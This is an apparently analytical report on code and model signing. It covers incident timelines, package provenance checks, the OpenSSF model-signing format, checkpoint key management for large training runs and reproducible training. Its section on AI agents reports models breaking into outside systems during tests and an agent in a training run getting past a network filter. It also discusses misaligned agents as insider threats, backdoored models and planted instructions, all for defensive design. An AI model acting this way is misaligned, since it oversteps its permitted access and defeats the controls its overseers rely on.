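Assuming that each defence works correctly also makes every column look better than it should. One of DigiCert's security sensors wasn't working when it was needed, and OpenAI's stricter package settings hadn't yet reached the devices that the TanStack malware infected. A fairer comparison would multiply each "Prevents" by the chance that the defence is working when an attack happens, but nobody has published good figures for that.

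### Preventing misuse or detecting it quickly

Prevention costs money and slows releases, so some engineers would rather accept occasional misuse and catch it early. How reasonable this is depends on how quickly past misuse was caught.

| Incident | Start | Discovery or disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMudhra | Key ceremony, 30 April 2025 | Wayne's report, 17 October 2026 | 535 days |
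| SolarWinds | Build date of the tampering program, 20 February 2020 | FireEye's disclosure, December 2020 | About 10 months |
| Bit9 | Earliest known malicious signature, 13 July 2012 | Warning from an outside party, 29 January 2013 | 200 days |
| XZ Utils | First release with the back door, February 2024 | Freund's report, 29 March 2024 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| DigiCert, second computer | Infection, 4 April 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 10 days |
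| OpenAI's Axios exposure | Malware runs, 31 March 2026 | OpenAI's announcement, 10 April 2026 | At most 10 days |
| DigiCert, first computer | Infection, 2 April 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 1 day |
| TanStack | First malicious release, 11 May 2026 | Public report the same day | 20 to 30 minutes |

(The discovery dates for DigiCert come from SecurityWeek. VPNCentral's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates* (2026) gives 4 April for the second infection.)

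These intervals don't all measure the same thing. The eMudhra figure is how long a weakness was open, with no known attack. The OpenAI figure ends with an announcement because the company didn't say when it first knew.

Outsiders discovered the problem, or prompted its discovery, in at least six of the seven incidents. Outsiders need something to inspect to find a problem, which helps explain why the attacks on public packages came to light sooner than those inside Bit9 and SolarWinds. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. For example, eMudhra's weak public keys were in public certificates for 17 months.

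Attacks on package registries are usually short. Across the 12 incidents that Santos-Grueiro replayed, the 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days. Users can therefore easily avoid most such releases by waiting before they install anything new, which gives others time to detect the attack. If pnpm had strictly refused any release less than a day old, it would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. OpenAI's signing workflow had no such wait, and SecurityWeek reports that the malicious Axios packages were live for only a few hours.

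Waiting delays security fixes as long as it delays attacks. The 41 releases include only attacks that somebody caught, and the XZ back door would have outlasted a seven-day wait. If every user waited, attacks that are found only when a victim notices something would take longer to find, although security companies that scan new packages don't depend on victims.

Supporters of prevention reply that some harm can't be undone. Bybit's attackers needed only minutes to take $1.5 billion, and malware can steal passwords the first time it runs. Cleanup can also lag behind detection. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak certificates for Firefox users with standard settings within three hours of the report, according to eMudhra's summary of Mozilla's account. But applications written in the Go language didn't get the fix until their developers rebuilt them with patched versions, as The Free Press Journal's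 *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?* explains.

For a company's own signing key, prevention seems clearly more useful than detection, because few people can see the misuse. Bit9 took 200 days to learn of it. For outside components, a company can't secure every maintainer's account, so it is probably better to wait briefly before adopting new releases and rely on others to detect a compromise.

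To settle the question, researchers would need to know when the harm occurred as well as when someone discovered the attack. npm could publish hourly download counts for each malicious version, and victims could report when the malware first ran and what it stole. If most of the damage happened in the first hour, discovery after a median of 3.1 hours would be too late for anyone who hadn't waited to install. Researchers would also need to know how many attacks the preventive controls had blocked. HSM owners could count the signing requests their devices refused, though some would be honest mistakes.

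### Signing offline after a compromised build

Even a careful offline signer can approve a malicious installer if an intruder controls the build machine. Requiring several people to approve a release arguably makes matters worse, because customers may trust that release more.

The offline signer still limits what the intruder can do. Suppose the intruder controls the backup company's build machine for six months, and the company publishes one release a month. With an online signing service, the intruder might get signatures for any number of files, including malware made for a single victim. With an offline signer, the intruder gets at most six signatures, each on an official release that security researchers can also download. Once the company discovers the break-in, it knows which six files to withdraw and has no reason to think anyone copied the key.

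This containment is useful, but it would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the attackers there wanted their code in the official update.

Offline approval protects against a bad build only if the approvers have independent evidence of what is in the file, and a build record is not enough. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) investigated 134 packages with recorded origins whose rebuilds did not match the originals byte for byte. They identified 185 causes of the mismatches. In 38 of these, the project's automated workflow had changed the source code before building it. In another 11, the commit used for the rebuild was not the one that had produced the package. An approver who reads the commit named in the record may therefore be reading slightly different code from what the company built, even when there is no attacker.

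A rebuild on a separate machine is much better evidence. The company is also better able to do one than an outsider, because it can record the exact tools it used. Solarin and colleagues found that differences in tool or component versions were the most common cause, accounting for 47 of the 185. The second machine has to be separate because, in Soeiro and colleagues' model, a flaw can let malicious code escape its build environment and reach other builds on the same host.

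An offline signer without a rebuild is worth having to protect the key, but a company shouldn't describe it to customers as a check on the software. If the company already has an offline signer, adding a rebuild is probably worth more than adding approvers, because the rebuild would give approvers a reason to refuse a bad release.

Several companies could test this fairly directly by letting a hired team take over their build machines and try to get a harmless marked file through the signing ceremony. Some of the companies would include a rebuild and others would not. If approvers without a rebuild caught the file about as often as those with one, the critics would be wrong about how much a ceremony can detect. Companies could also publish how many releases their approvers had refused, and why.

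### Whether users check what publishers offer

Signatures and build records protect only users whose machines check them. Phones and Macs check app signatures by default. Package registries leave much of the checking optional, and recent studies have mostly measured whether publishers provide signatures and build records, not whether users check them.

| What the researchers measured | Sample | Date | Result |
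|---|---|---|---|
| Packages whose latest release has a signed build record | Packages in npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems | May 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages with provenance | Packages with at least four releases since April 2024 | September 2026 | 51.4% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with provenance | Packages with at least four releases since April 2024 | September 2026 | 25.9% |
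| Projects that enable pnpm's rule against weaker evidence | Public repositories on GitHub | September 2026 | 4,516 |

The first row comes from Solarin and colleagues and the others from Santos-Grueiro. The first and third rows look contradictory but probably aren't. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of the randomly chosen candidates had released often enough to be included. If the rest had no provenance, the share among all random packages would be about 13.7% of 25.9%, or 3.5%, which is within Solarin and colleagues' range. (This is rough, because the 13.7% covers five registries and not npm alone.)

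Only the last row concerns signature checking. It gives the number of projects, not the share of users, and excludes private repositories. Neither study measured how many installations include a signature check. Default settings are another clue to how common checking is. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, can add its own signature to packages, but the installer doesn't require that signature by default.

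Users have some reason to leave these checks off. Santos-Grueiro turned on pnpm's rule and tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 16 of the popular packages and 76 of the others. One old release of a component called semver, version 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. It was a genuine security fix, but a maintainer had published it by hand without the provenance that earlier releases had, so pnpm reported it as a possible takeover.

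Many users respond by making exceptions. Of the 4,516 projects, 37.1% exempt at least one release, and 290 exempt whole packages. Exempting a whole package is dangerous. A project that exempted all of Axios because pnpm had blocked the maintainers' version 0.30.3 would also have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4.

Stricter checks can raise many more false alarms. Warning users whenever the full identity in a package's signing certificate changes would have flagged 75.8% of the packages that had at least two signatures with such certificates, largely because the identity includes the branch or version label that the project signed from. Ignoring that label reduced the figure to 13.9%.

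Even users who tolerate the alarms get only partial protection from pnpm's rule. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. In a larger count of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier evidence for the rule to compare with. The rule also flagged none of the 119 malicious versions that attackers published through the projects' own trusted workflows.

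Rebuilding doesn't yet fill this gap for most packages. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,000 packages without build records, using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if any differences from the original were limited to known non-executable material, such as documentation or package metadata.

| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Share of all packages that matched |
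|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. A user who required npm packages to pass this test would have to reject nearly three quarters of them, and almost all of those rejected would presumably be harmless.

Packages with build records matched much more often when rebuilt, but mostly because the projects that publish such records also have tidier builds. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the records, using them raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points.

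The evidence suggests that few people choose to check, and that those who do get so many false alarms that they loosen their rules. Making checks the default probably matters more than persuading people to check. Santos-Grueiro compares this with a scheme that let websites tell browsers which keys to accept. Few sites used it, many of those made mistakes, and Chrome eventually removed it. Certificate Transparency, which Chrome made compulsory, has been more successful.

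Registries and package managers could count, with users' consent, how many installations verify a signature and how many continue after a failure. Researchers could also study whether delaying new releases prevents infections. Since version 11, pnpm has by default preferred releases at least a day old, though it will take a newer one if nothing older fits. Among the projects in Santos-Grueiro's search that named an exact version of pnpm, 34.4% still named version 10 or earlier. After the next big npm attack, researchers could compare infections in those projects with infections in projects using version 11 or later, allowing for the likelihood that projects that update promptly are more careful in other ways too.

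## Managing keys for a large training run

A company that trains a large AI model can make every signature check compulsory, because its own machines both produce and load most of the files in a training run. But it has far more to sign than the backup-software company, which publishes one release a month. A training cluster may save a new copy of the model every half hour for months, which is too often for a quorum of people to meet each time.

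A training run feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Large runs use thousands of accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do this arithmetic quickly. An attacker who changes the code, the data or the saved weights can change the finished model. In a blog post about its model-signing library, Google describes a model as a collection of weights that nobody can inspect, so reviewers are unlikely to find the change afterwards.

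### What needs a signature

*Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, lists datasets, algorithms, models, configurations and software frameworks, and argues for checking integrity at every step. The table below adds the containers, drivers and firmware underneath. It shows one sensible way to divide the work, not an industry rule.

| Object | Who signs | Who verifies, and when | What a forged signature would permit |
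|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and libraries | Reviewers for the company's own code, publishers for outside libraries | The build machine, at every build | Running the attacker's code throughout the run |
| Containers | The build platform | Each server, whenever it starts a container | Running the attacker's code on every server that starts the container |
| Drivers and firmware | The maker of the chip or server | The server or chip, at each update and each start | Control below the operating system, where other checks can't see it |
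| Data manifest | The data team, after screening the data | The program that reads the data, at launch and for each file | Teaching the model hidden behaviour |
| Job configuration | The person launching the run and a second approver | The scheduler, at every launch and restart | Sending genuine code to the wrong data or checkpoint |
| Checkpoint | The training job | Any machine that loads it, every time | Replacing the model partway through the run |
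| Released weights | A quorum of release approvers | Customers and the company's own servers, before each load | Giving users a tampered model |

The AI company doesn't hold the keys for its accelerators' firmware, so it depends on the chipmaker to protect them. An attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can switch off its memory isolation, its attestation and the encryption of its data, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable government hackers. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes current checks for covering the model but not the drivers and libraries that run it.

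Users need a precise rule about whose signature to accept on a container. NVIDIA tells users of its AICR cluster tools to verify a container by its hash because its tag can be reassigned, like the floating tag in OpenAI's signing workflow. It also tells them to accept only a signing identity that names the exact release, since a looser rule would accept the genuine signature on any other release. Any project can call the workflow that signs the containers, so users also have to check which project called it.

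An attacker can compromise a training run by combining validly signed objects that don't belong together. Suppose the company has two signed data manifests, one for the main run and one for an experiment that deliberately uses poisoned data. An attacker who can edit the job configuration can point the main run at the poisoned data, and every signature check will pass. The configuration should therefore contain the hashes of the exact container, data manifest and starting checkpoint, and two people should approve it. Restarts should use the same approved configuration, with only the checkpoint's hash changing.

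A signed data manifest shows that the training job read the approved files, but those files could still be malicious. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but they concede that reliably detecting malicious data is an unsolved research problem. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording the datasets' hashes in an append-only log before training begins. If someone later found a poisoned file, investigators could check the log to see whether the run had used it, even if an intruder had since rewritten the manifest.

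### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A finished model is usually a folder containing weights, settings and a tokenizer, which converts text into the units that the model processes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced it in June 2025, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, explains the design. Signing works like this:

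1. The signing program hashes each file. It can hash files in parallel and divide extremely large ones into parts.
2. It writes a manifest that ties each file's name to its hash. The manifest uses in-toto, a standard form for signed statements about software.
3. It puts the manifest in a simple envelope and signs it.
4. It saves the envelope, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file, in the format that Sigstore uses. The model's own files don't change.

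To verify the model, the user's machine checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The signer can use a Sigstore identity, a certificate from a CA or a plain key pair. The Python package *model-signing 1.1.1*, which implements the format, also supports PKCS #11 devices, so a company can keep its model-signing key in an HSM.

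CoSAI is right to recommend short-lived certificates as protection against leaked keys, but its example, SolarWinds, is wrong because the attackers never needed a key.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication. The signature protects the model from then on, but an insider could change the weights after training ends and before the model is signed. CoSAI raises this risk and advises producers to sign models as early as possible, then again when they publish them.

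Under NVIDIA's instructions, users fetch the model, its signature and the certificate for checking it from the same NGC service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. Any download that comes with its own key has this weakness. A careful user would save the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and reuse it.

Google developed its library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and recommends Sigstore as the default way to sign. It wants developers to sign a model during training and verify it whenever somebody uploads it, deploys it or uses it in another training run. It hopes that training software will eventually do this automatically. HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, is adopting OMS.

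Public logging can't rule out showing different users different models without independent witnesses, so Google overstates its case when it says that Sigstore makes this impossible. Google is more careful about training. It says that users can trust a signed model only if "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", which a company can't assume when an intruder may be on its network.

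By 2026, signing models was more common among publishers than checking signatures was on servers. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) studied KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters. He found that publishers' adoption of signing was real, but operators still had to set up verification of downloaded models by hand. An add-on from the Sigstore project can check OMS signatures before a model starts, but only on jobs that operators have marked. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe's download program, and the KServe project was still reviewing his proposal when he wrote the paper.

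Some publishers sign only part of a model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a model's templates, the text and code that wrap a user's request before the model receives it. If the publisher signed only the weights, an attacker can change the template and the signature remains valid. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open model-sharing sites. OMS can cover every file, but it also lets users verify only the ones they need. A verifier that uses this option should refuse to load any file it did not check, including files that aren't in the manifest.

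A signature also stops matching when somebody quantises the model, storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) studies this mismatch. CoSAI recommends that whoever quantises a model verify the original, sign the new version and pass on the record of where it came from. Users then have to trust whoever converted the model as well as whoever trained it.

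### A 90-day run with 4,320 checkpoints

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company trains a model for 90 days and saves a 10-terabyte checkpoint every 30 minutes. The training machines write each checkpoint as 2,000 separate files called shards.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 90 × 48 | 4,320 |
| Size of one shard | 10 TB ÷ 2,000 | 5 GB |
| Shard hashes | 4,320 × 2,000 | 8.64 million |
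| Space for all the hashes | 8.64 million × 32 bytes | About 276 MB |
| Space for all the checkpoints | 4,320 × 10 TB | 43.2 petabytes |

The company can combine each checkpoint's 2,000 hashes in a Merkle tree, like the one in a transparency log, and sign only the root. This reduces the number of signatures over the whole run from 8.64 million to 4,320, or one every half hour. A machine that loads a single shard can check it with 11 other hashes from the tree, without reading the other 9.995 terabytes.

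Hashing a checkpoint takes more computation than signing it. If one computer hashes a gigabyte a second, it needs almost three hours for a checkpoint, and by then the run has saved five more. The machines that write the shards can finish in seconds if each hashes its own. They should hash the data before it leaves their memory, because a hash computed from the stored copy would not reveal changes made on the way to storage.

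Kliukovkin's measurements suggest that the added delay can be tiny. Hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to delivery time, but hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. He tested the delivery of finished models of up to 140 GB, so a company would need to repeat the test on its own checkpoints. Intel researchers are working on moving hashing to the GPUs, according to OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025).

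The company can keep every hash even if it deletes most of the checkpoints. That record matters if somebody steals the signing key.

#### A stolen checkpoint key

Suppose an intruder copies the online signing key at the end of day 50 and the company discovers the theft at the end of day 60. The run has saved 480 checkpoints in those ten days, and the intruder could have replaced any of them with an altered version that has a valid signature.

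The figure of 480 assumes that the earlier checkpoints have trustworthy timestamps. Without such timestamps, the intruder can backdate a forgery, and all 2,880 checkpoints saved since the first day are in doubt.

An altered checkpoint has no effect until a machine loads it. While the run continues normally, it uses the weights in the accelerators' memory, and the stored copies are only backups. Investigators should therefore start by examining the restarts. If the run crashed on day 53 and resumed from an altered checkpoint, everything it has computed since then depends on that file. The later checkpoints are suspect even if the job signed them with a new, uncompromised key.

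Without better evidence, the safest choice is to return to the last checkpoint from day 50 and repeat ten days of training, a ninth of the run.

#### Weekly countersigning

The company could ask a quorum to sign each week's 336 checkpoint roots with an offline key. If the quorum signs at the end of days 7, 14 and so on, the day 56 signing covers the first six days after the theft. That appears to clear 288 of the 480 checkpoints and leave 192 in doubt.

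Whether the approvers' signature adds protection depends on where they get the hashes they sign. If they copy them from the online signing service or the stored checkpoints, the intruder can supply hashes of forged checkpoints. The approvers will sign those hashes, and the forgeries will have two valid signatures instead of one.

The approvers need a record that the intruder couldn't change with the stolen key. As the training machines save each checkpoint, they could send their shard hashes directly to a separate write-once log run by different administrators. At the ceremony, a program would compare the roots from that log with those from the signing service and stop if any differed.

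With such a log, the company could check all 480 checkpoints on the day it discovered the theft, without waiting for a ceremony. Countersigning adds protection against someone rewriting the log later, but this is less important than having the log.

A log of this kind can't detect an intruder on the training machines themselves, because the intruder would save altered weights and report the matching hashes. Somebody would have to repeat part of the training to detect the change.

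### Three ways to arrange the keys

A company could use one central key for everything, give each job its own short-lived key, or sign checkpoints with online keys and reserve an offline key for releases.

| | One central key | A short-lived key per job | Online keys under an offline release key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Brief for every signature | Brief, plus a request for each new certificate | Brief for checkpoints, hours or days for a release |
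| What a stolen online key puts in doubt | Everything signed since the theft, in every run | One job's checkpoints from the key's lifetime | Checkpoints, but not earlier releases |
| Restart after a machine fails | Simple, because every machine trusts the same key | The new job needs a new key and must accept the old job's signatures | As for the online keys chosen |
| What one insider could sign | Anything, if they run the signing service | Any job's checkpoints, if they run the scheduler or CA | Checkpoints, but not a release |
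| Effect of a signing outage | No job or release gets a signature | Jobs continue until their certificates expire | Checkpoints as for the online keys, while releases can continue |

The central key is the easiest to set up. It can stay in an HSM, and a machine that joins the cluster needs only one public key. But every run depends on the central key, so if the company has 20 runs like the one above, ten days of misuse would put 9,600 checkpoints in doubt.

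If a key lasts 24 hours and belongs to one job, a thief who copies it can cast doubt on at most 48 checkpoints. An intruder who stays on the training machine can cast doubt on more, because they can use each new key as the job receives it. The TanStack attacker used a job's identity in a similar way. The internal CA is also a target.

Hardware fails routinely in a cluster with thousands of accelerators, and short-lived keys need more care when it does. The replacement job gets a new certificate but must load a checkpoint signed under the old one, which may have expired. The rule for accepting checkpoints therefore has to specify the run instead of a particular key, and each signature needs a trustworthy timestamp. Staff will probably discover any mistake in this rule during a crash, when the pressure to switch off verification is greatest.

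A certificate's lifetime determines whether the company can keep signing checkpoints during an outage of the certificate authority (CA). With Sigstore's ten-minute certificates, a three-hour outage would leave six checkpoints unsigned. A 24-hour certificate would usually outlast the outage, but a thief would have longer to use a stolen key.

For a large run, the best arrangement is probably to combine the approaches in the last two columns. Each job signs its checkpoints with its own short-lived key, and a quorum signs only the models that leave the training network. A company that releases ten models a year would then hold ten signing ceremonies a year. Signing every checkpoint by quorum would require 4,320 ceremonies for a single run. The company can also replace a stolen job key without affecting models already released.

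Staff usually fine-tune and convert the weights after the last checkpoint, so the approvers can't check the released weights by comparing them directly with that checkpoint. An intruder can make a change at any of these steps. Each step should therefore verify its input and sign a record that links the input's hash to the output's. The approvers can then follow these records back to a checkpoint in the independent log.

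### When to stop and when to carry on

A check "fails closed" if the system refuses to continue when verification fails or can't run. If every check failed closed, a broken signing service could stop thousands of expensive accelerators, and staff would soon look for a way around the checks. The company should make checks fail closed where an unverified file could have effects that deleting the file wouldn't undo.

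A server shouldn't start a container before checking it, because a malicious one can copy the weights or steal a password in the first minute. The same goes for firmware, drivers and job configurations. Data must also be checked before the job reads it, because removing the influence of bad data from the weights afterwards may mean going back to an earlier checkpoint.

The training system must also refuse to load any checkpoint that fails verification or can't be verified. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can run code when a program opens them, so the system must check the signature before opening the file. CoSAI cites a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that a company might add to its signature checks.

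Signing a new checkpoint can wait. If the signing service goes down for three hours, the job can keep training and queue six roots, provided that no machine loads those checkpoints until they are signed. If a server crashes during the outage, the run returns to the last signed checkpoint and loses up to about three and a half hours of work. That loss is acceptable, and it limits what an intruder gains by causing the outage. The job should also send the queued hashes to the independent log immediately, so that nobody can alter them before signing resumes.

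The company can also delay copying hashes to a public log and writing records that only investigators will read. But it needs a deadline for these delayed steps and for any missing signatures, because a job that runs unsigned for a week has in practice stopped using signatures.

The timing of a file check matters because the files can change afterward. In Kliukovkin's design for KServe, the download program compares the files with an expected hash and refuses to continue if they differ. He points out that another program sharing the storage could still change the files after that check. If only the model server restarts, it reads the stored files again without a new check. His design reduces the risk by giving the model server read-only access. A training cluster could instead hash each shard as the accelerator's host reads it into memory, which leaves less time for the shard to be changed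 between the check and its use.

### What security standards ask for

The most detailed requirements come from Thiergart and colleagues, who published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. Their organisation, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable states' top-priority operations by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but the document states that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement.

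The draft puts all machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that already has an air gap. Its main rules on signing are strict:

- Only software on an approved list may run in an enclave, after testing and signing. Staff can't write and run code there interactively.
- Accelerators must check the signature on all code before executing it, down to the small programs that perform individual operations.
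- They must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host computer.
- They must keep their own keys in hardware that the host can't read.
- Critical operations on the weights need two authorised people.

Existing accelerators don't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the host's processor to verify code, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to verify it independently. They also worry that an attacker could combine permitted operations to leak data, since signing each operation doesn't verify the sequence. Among other solutions, they propose that the firmware accept only approved sequences, much as a signed job configuration allows only an approved set of files.

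Applying the rule against unsigned code everywhere would slow research considerably, so the draft lets experiments run outside the enclaves without full human review, in confined environments with few privileges. This seems a sensible compromise, but it makes the step where experimental code is approved for the enclaves the obvious place to attack.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a European standard from December 2025, requires much less. AI News reports that developers must supply cryptographic hashes so that customers can verify a model's components. An intruder on the download site could replace the hashes along with the model, so requiring a signature from a key kept elsewhere would be stronger.

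In May 2025, US agencies and their foreign partners issued guidance on AI data. According to Executive Gov (2025), it recommends digitally signing trusted revisions of data and keeping records of where the data came from. In March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated its guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries. New Zealand's edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, leaves each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise. These documents may influence contracts and audits, but a company can follow them and still leave its checkpoints unsigned.

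CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature ties a model's files to the identity of its creator. At the second, signed records link the model to the earlier models and other components it was built from. The third adds detailed records of how the company trained the model, and software can check these records against a policy. NVIDIA's catalogue signatures appear to be at the first level. A customer can't learn from them which data or training settings NVIDIA used, two of the questions that Marcela Melara of Intel listed in OpenSSF's talk.

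There is no agreed standard for linking these records. Sharif has proposed one in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under the proposal, each stage from the training data to the model's answers produces a signed statement that refers to the previous stage. Sharif objects that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing a product's components, describe a model's history without any cryptographic check. A publisher can sign the list separately, as NVIDIA does with the CycloneDX lists for its AICR containers, but the signature doesn't prove that the listed steps took place.

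### AI agents inside the network

Companies that train AI models increasingly use AI agents, programs that can write code, run commands and carry out tasks with many steps. An agent that helps with training may be able to edit source code and launch jobs, access that an outside attacker might spend months trying to get.

There is good reason to count these agents as possible attackers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI later said an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. These incidents don't show that an agent would forge a checkpoint, but the access the agents gained matters more here than their reasons. An attacker can also cause an agent to do harm by planting instructions in something it reads.

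Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, which may sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network. They argue that defences against states also protect against much of this threat, but the first version of their standard has no measures specifically for AI models. This gap is important because automated AI research is one of the standard's stated main uses.

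Several of the arrangements above also limit misuse by agents. If agents can't reach the offline key, they can't sign a release without deceiving people. If each job has its own key, an agent that misuses one affects only one run. The company should also keep agents off the machines that run the signing service, the scheduler's identity system and the independent log. Otherwise an agent with permission to fix an ordinary bug in the scheduler could give itself a valid identity for any job.

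Agents also need their own identities. If an agent works through an employee's account, its commits and signing requests will appear in the logs as that employee's. Ordinary component lists won't resolve this. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that they don't record which session made a change, which model and tools produced it, or whether a person reviewed it. A signed record with those details would let the build system require human review of any change an agent made to the signing code.

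Approval by a second agent is much weaker than approval by a second person if both agents run the same model. They may share a flaw, or the same hidden instruction may mislead both, much as one altered website misled all of Bybit's approvers. Thiergart and colleagues warn about code written to deceive AI reviewers. An AI review can still catch mistakes that people miss, but the company shouldn't count it towards the quorum for a release.

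## Whether outsiders can check a signed model

A customer who verifies a signed model learns that nobody has changed the weights since the company signed them. The signature doesn't prove that the declared code and data produced those weights, because an insider could have swapped in different weights before the release ceremony.

The signature also can't show that the model lacks hidden behaviour. A model with a backdoor acts normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase that only the attacker knows, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Confirming the model's origin doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because a company can follow its declared training process exactly and still use data that somebody has poisoned.

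With ordinary software, an outsider can rebuild the program from its source and compare hashes. This is harder with a model, because rebuilding it takes as much compute as the original training run and an honest rebuild usually gives a different hash. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that even developers who publish their weights, data and training recipe therefore leave room for undisclosed data or a backdoor. Anyone who follows the recipe gets slightly different weights and can't tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

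### Why repeated training gives different weights

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A company can make these repeatable by recording the seed, the number the software uses to generate them, but rounding is harder to control.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result of their floating-point arithmetic.

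Every matrix multiplication in training adds up long lists of numbers, and a GPU divides each sum among thousands of threads that run at once. If each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on timing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, names this varying order as the typical cause of nondeterministic training. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a rounding difference in the last digit can grow over thousands of steps.

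Fixing the order on one machine doesn't help an outsider with different hardware. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs normally don't. The same seed also gives different random numbers on chips from different makers. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish determinism, the same result on the same machine, from reproducibility, the same bits on different kinds of hardware.

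### The cost of identical results

Determinism on one kind of machine is becoming more practical. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a program for one of the main calculations in a language model, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. The scheduling methods in *DASH* make the deterministic backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, up to 1.28 times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4* claims "minimal performance overhead" for deterministic calculations throughout training, though this is the developer's own description.

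*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes similar progress in running finished models. One early method for getting identical outputs reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and later engineering cut the loss to about 34%. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility of large models is a "tractable engineering problem". This seems right for determinism, but reproducibility across different hardware is still computationally demanding.

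The most complete example is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that Donaghy and colleagues trained at the company Gensyn. They trained it on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text) using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Their software, RepOps, fixes the order of every addition and makes different chips follow the same rounding rules. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and should get the published hash.

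Donaghy and colleagues say their method takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch, the usual training software, not counting the time spent hashing the model. The real run hashed the model after every step, and their measurements with hashing on give a ratio of about 6.7. They expect to remove most of the hashing time by moving that work to the GPUs.

They themselves used the hashes when engineering problems forced them to restart the run several times. Each restart repeated some steps from an earlier checkpoint, and they compared the new hashes with the old ones.

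Checking the whole model still takes a lot of work. The run used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, so repeating it on a single H100 would take more than three and a half years. Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps, but they would all depend on RepOps, which Gensyn calls proprietary. A flaw in RepOps could therefore mislead them all in the same way, much as a shared compiler can mislead independent rebuilders.

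### Rerunning randomly chosen segments

An outsider can check part of a run instead of all of it. The 90-day run in the earlier example saved 4,320 checkpoints, which divide it into 4,320 half-hour segments. A check would work like this:

1. During training, the company publishes the root hash of every checkpoint, along with hashes of the code, the data and the order in which the run used the data.
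2. After the run ends, an auditor chooses 300 segments at random, using a number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of a later block in a public blockchain.
3. The company supplies the starting checkpoint and data for each chosen segment, and the auditor checks them against the published hashes.
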